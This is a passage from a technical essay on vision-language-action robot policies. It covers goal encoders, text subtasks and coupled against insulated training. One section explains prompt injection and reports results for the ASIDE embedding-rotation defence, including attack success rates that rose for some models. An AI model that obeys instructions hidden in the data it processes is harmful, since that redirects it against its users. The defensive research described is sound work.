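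This method also trains the model without the part that will be removed, using only the adapter it will keep, on separate coding problems that allow no cheating. Both newer methods thus train the model in the configuration that the developer will need later, which knowledge insulation does not do. A developer who wants a robot policy to be repairable might similarly train its action expert with several goal encoders, so that the expert learns to work with more than one. That would resemble Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal to train concept models for the case in which someone sets their concepts to the true values.

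### Passing the goal as text

Another way to separate the parts is to make one of them write the goal in words. A planner reads the user's request and writes a subtask, and a controller turns the subtask into movements. A person can see a wrong subtask and replace it before the robot moves. If the planner learned from sentences written by people, text also removes the ambiguity over *T*, because the words have meanings that don't depend on the controller.

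π0.5 works this way when it writes its own subtasks. Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues (2026), in *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, point out that developers can then train the two steps on different data. For the step from "clean the bedroom" to "pick up the pillow", they can use examples from the web or from people who guide a robot through a long task one instruction at a time. This data needs no recorded movements, so it is a cheap way to correct a planner. In π0.5, though, the same backbone writes the subtask and then reads it, and training it on new subtasks could change how it controls the arm. In hierarchical systems, which *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also covers, one model passes the text to another, and a developer can retrain the planner without touching the controller's weights.

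A written goal helps only if the controller acts on it. The policies that Jiang and colleagues tested had a correct instruction and still went to the scene's usual object, and a controller could ignore a correct subtask in the same way. Text can also lose information that a set of vectors might have kept. "Pick up the mug" leaves out which of two mugs the user meant and how full it is, and the controller may not be able to recover this from the camera image. Writing the sentence also takes time, though some systems reduce the delay. VLingNav, a navigation model described in the survey, writes out its reasoning only when necessary.

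The text can also look right while the movement is wrong. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, trained a driving model that writes a short explanation before its action expert plans a path. An automatic judge compared these explanations with reference versions. Within each of two groups, the models differed in whether the expert's loss also trained the backbone. The models with less accurate paths passed slightly more often, 63.0% against 61.3% of the time in one group and 62.0% against 61.2% in the other. These gaps are within the margin of error, whereas the paths clearly differed in accuracy. The expert can read the backbone's vectors for the images as well as for the explanation, so it can plan a path without following the explanation. An engineer who wants to correct the goal by editing text has to either prevent the expert from bypassing the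 text or check that the robot responds to the edit.

### Marking which text is an instruction

To read its goal correctly, a model must first identify which part of its input states the goal. A language model asked to summarise emails may follow an instruction contained in one of them instead of summarising it. This is called prompt injection. Ordinary models give a word the same initial vector wherever it occurs, so they must infer from context whether it belongs to an instruction or to the material they should process.

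In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) build the distinction between instructions and data into the network. The model receives a word with embedding vector *E*ᵢ as *E*ᵢ when it occurs in an instruction and as *RE*ᵢ when it occurs in the data, where *R* is a fixed rotation that takes each pair of coordinates (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (−*x*₂, *x*₁). The rotation adds no parameters. The developer applies it to a pretrained model, then fine-tunes the model on ordinary instructions so that it learns what the two kinds of vectors mean.

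To measure the effect, the researchers placed an unrelated command either in the instruction or in the data and checked whether the model carried it out. A model scores well if it obeys the command only when it appears in the instruction. Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with models that marked the boundaries with special tokens and a written explanation. The models' general usefulness stayed about the same, except that Mistral 7B did worse on one of the two measures.

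Resistance to attacks improved on average, but not for every model and test. The average success rate of attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of commands hidden in text, and from 15.3% to 8.8% on a similar test with code. But in Llama 2 13B, the success rate of attacks hidden in code rose from 14.8% to 17.3%. On a test in which users tried to make the models break their rules, the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 66.0% to 78.4%. None of the models had special training against attacks, so the changes come from the architecture combined with ordinary fine-tuning.

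A later layer could in principle undo *R*, as it could any invertible transformation, but experiments suggest that this doesn't happen. Linear probes distinguished instructions from data perfectly in the first layers and remained more accurate than in the other models throughout the network. An earlier method that added a learned offset instead of rotating also started with perfect separation, but lost most of its advantage in later layers. When the researchers gave an injected command the unrotated vectors of an instruction, the model obeyed it almost twice as often.

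The method requires the surrounding software to know in advance which text is an instruction, and the tests covered only single exchanges. It also separates text only by role, so a model that has learned to treat "mug" as "bowl" would make the same mistake with perfectly marked instructions. Because both vectors for a word come from the same row of the embedding table, moving the row for "mug" would also change how the model reads the word in data. The result matters for goal reading mainly because it shows that a distinction imposed at the input can survive many layers of shared weights.

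### Separation against joint training

If gradients from a policy's later parts help its earlier parts learn to provide useful information, keeping the parts separate may make the policy perform worse. The best evidence for this comes from a controlled comparison by Hancock and colleagues, who independently varied whether the backbone learned to predict action tokens and whether the expert's loss could also train the backbone. They call training "coupled" when the expert's loss could train the backbone and "insulated" when a stop-gradient prevented it. The data and architecture stayed the same within each comparison.

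The first three rows of the table show average progress along a route in a driving simulator, where 1 is the whole route. The last two show average progress on three simulated kitchen tasks for two robot policies, one of which is a reimplementation of π0.5.

| Test | Tokens, insulated | Tokens, coupled | No tokens, insulated | No tokens, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, both parts trained from the start | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
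| Driving, backbone trained first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Driving, expert trained first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |
| Kitchen tasks, π0.5 | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| Kitchen tasks, MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Coupled training did better in nine of the ten comparisons and about equally well in the other. Its advantage was largest without action tokens, when an insulated backbone gets no direct information about movement. This agrees with Driess and colleagues' warning that insulation makes sense only with such tokens. According to Hancock and colleagues, two recent driving models, Qwen-Drive-1.0 and UniDriveVLA, nevertheless block the expert's gradients or freeze the backbone without training it on action tokens.

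These results are weaker than the table suggests. The researchers trained each version once, so they can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs, and they ran all the driving and kitchen tests in simulation. Faster progress sometimes came with more collisions, as it did for the coupled models when one part trained first and the backbone learned from action tokens. The insulated policies may also have had too little data. The published π0.5, trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot recordings, scored 40.0% on the kitchen tasks in another team's test, above all four versions here. The reimplementation relied mostly on a 350-hour dataset.

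The two studies also measured different things, which matters more for repair. Driess and colleagues tested whether a robot chose the object that a person named. Each kitchen environment that Hancock and colleagues used has a single task, so a policy could score well by recognising the kitchen alone. Coupling may therefore improve control while making the policy worse at reading instructions. Mixing image questions and captions into the training data, as both teams did, may prevent much of that loss. If so, a developer could train the parts jointly with little harm to instruction reading.

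The current evidence for joint training is better control in a careful but small comparison, while insulation is supported by better language following in real-robot tests with few trials. Neither result shows that an insulated backbone is easier to repair. A researcher could test this by training two policies that differ only in the stop-gradient, correcting the same misreading in both backbones, and comparing how well the unchanged experts perform with the corrected backbones. Insulation might do worse in this test because its expert has done all of the adapting.
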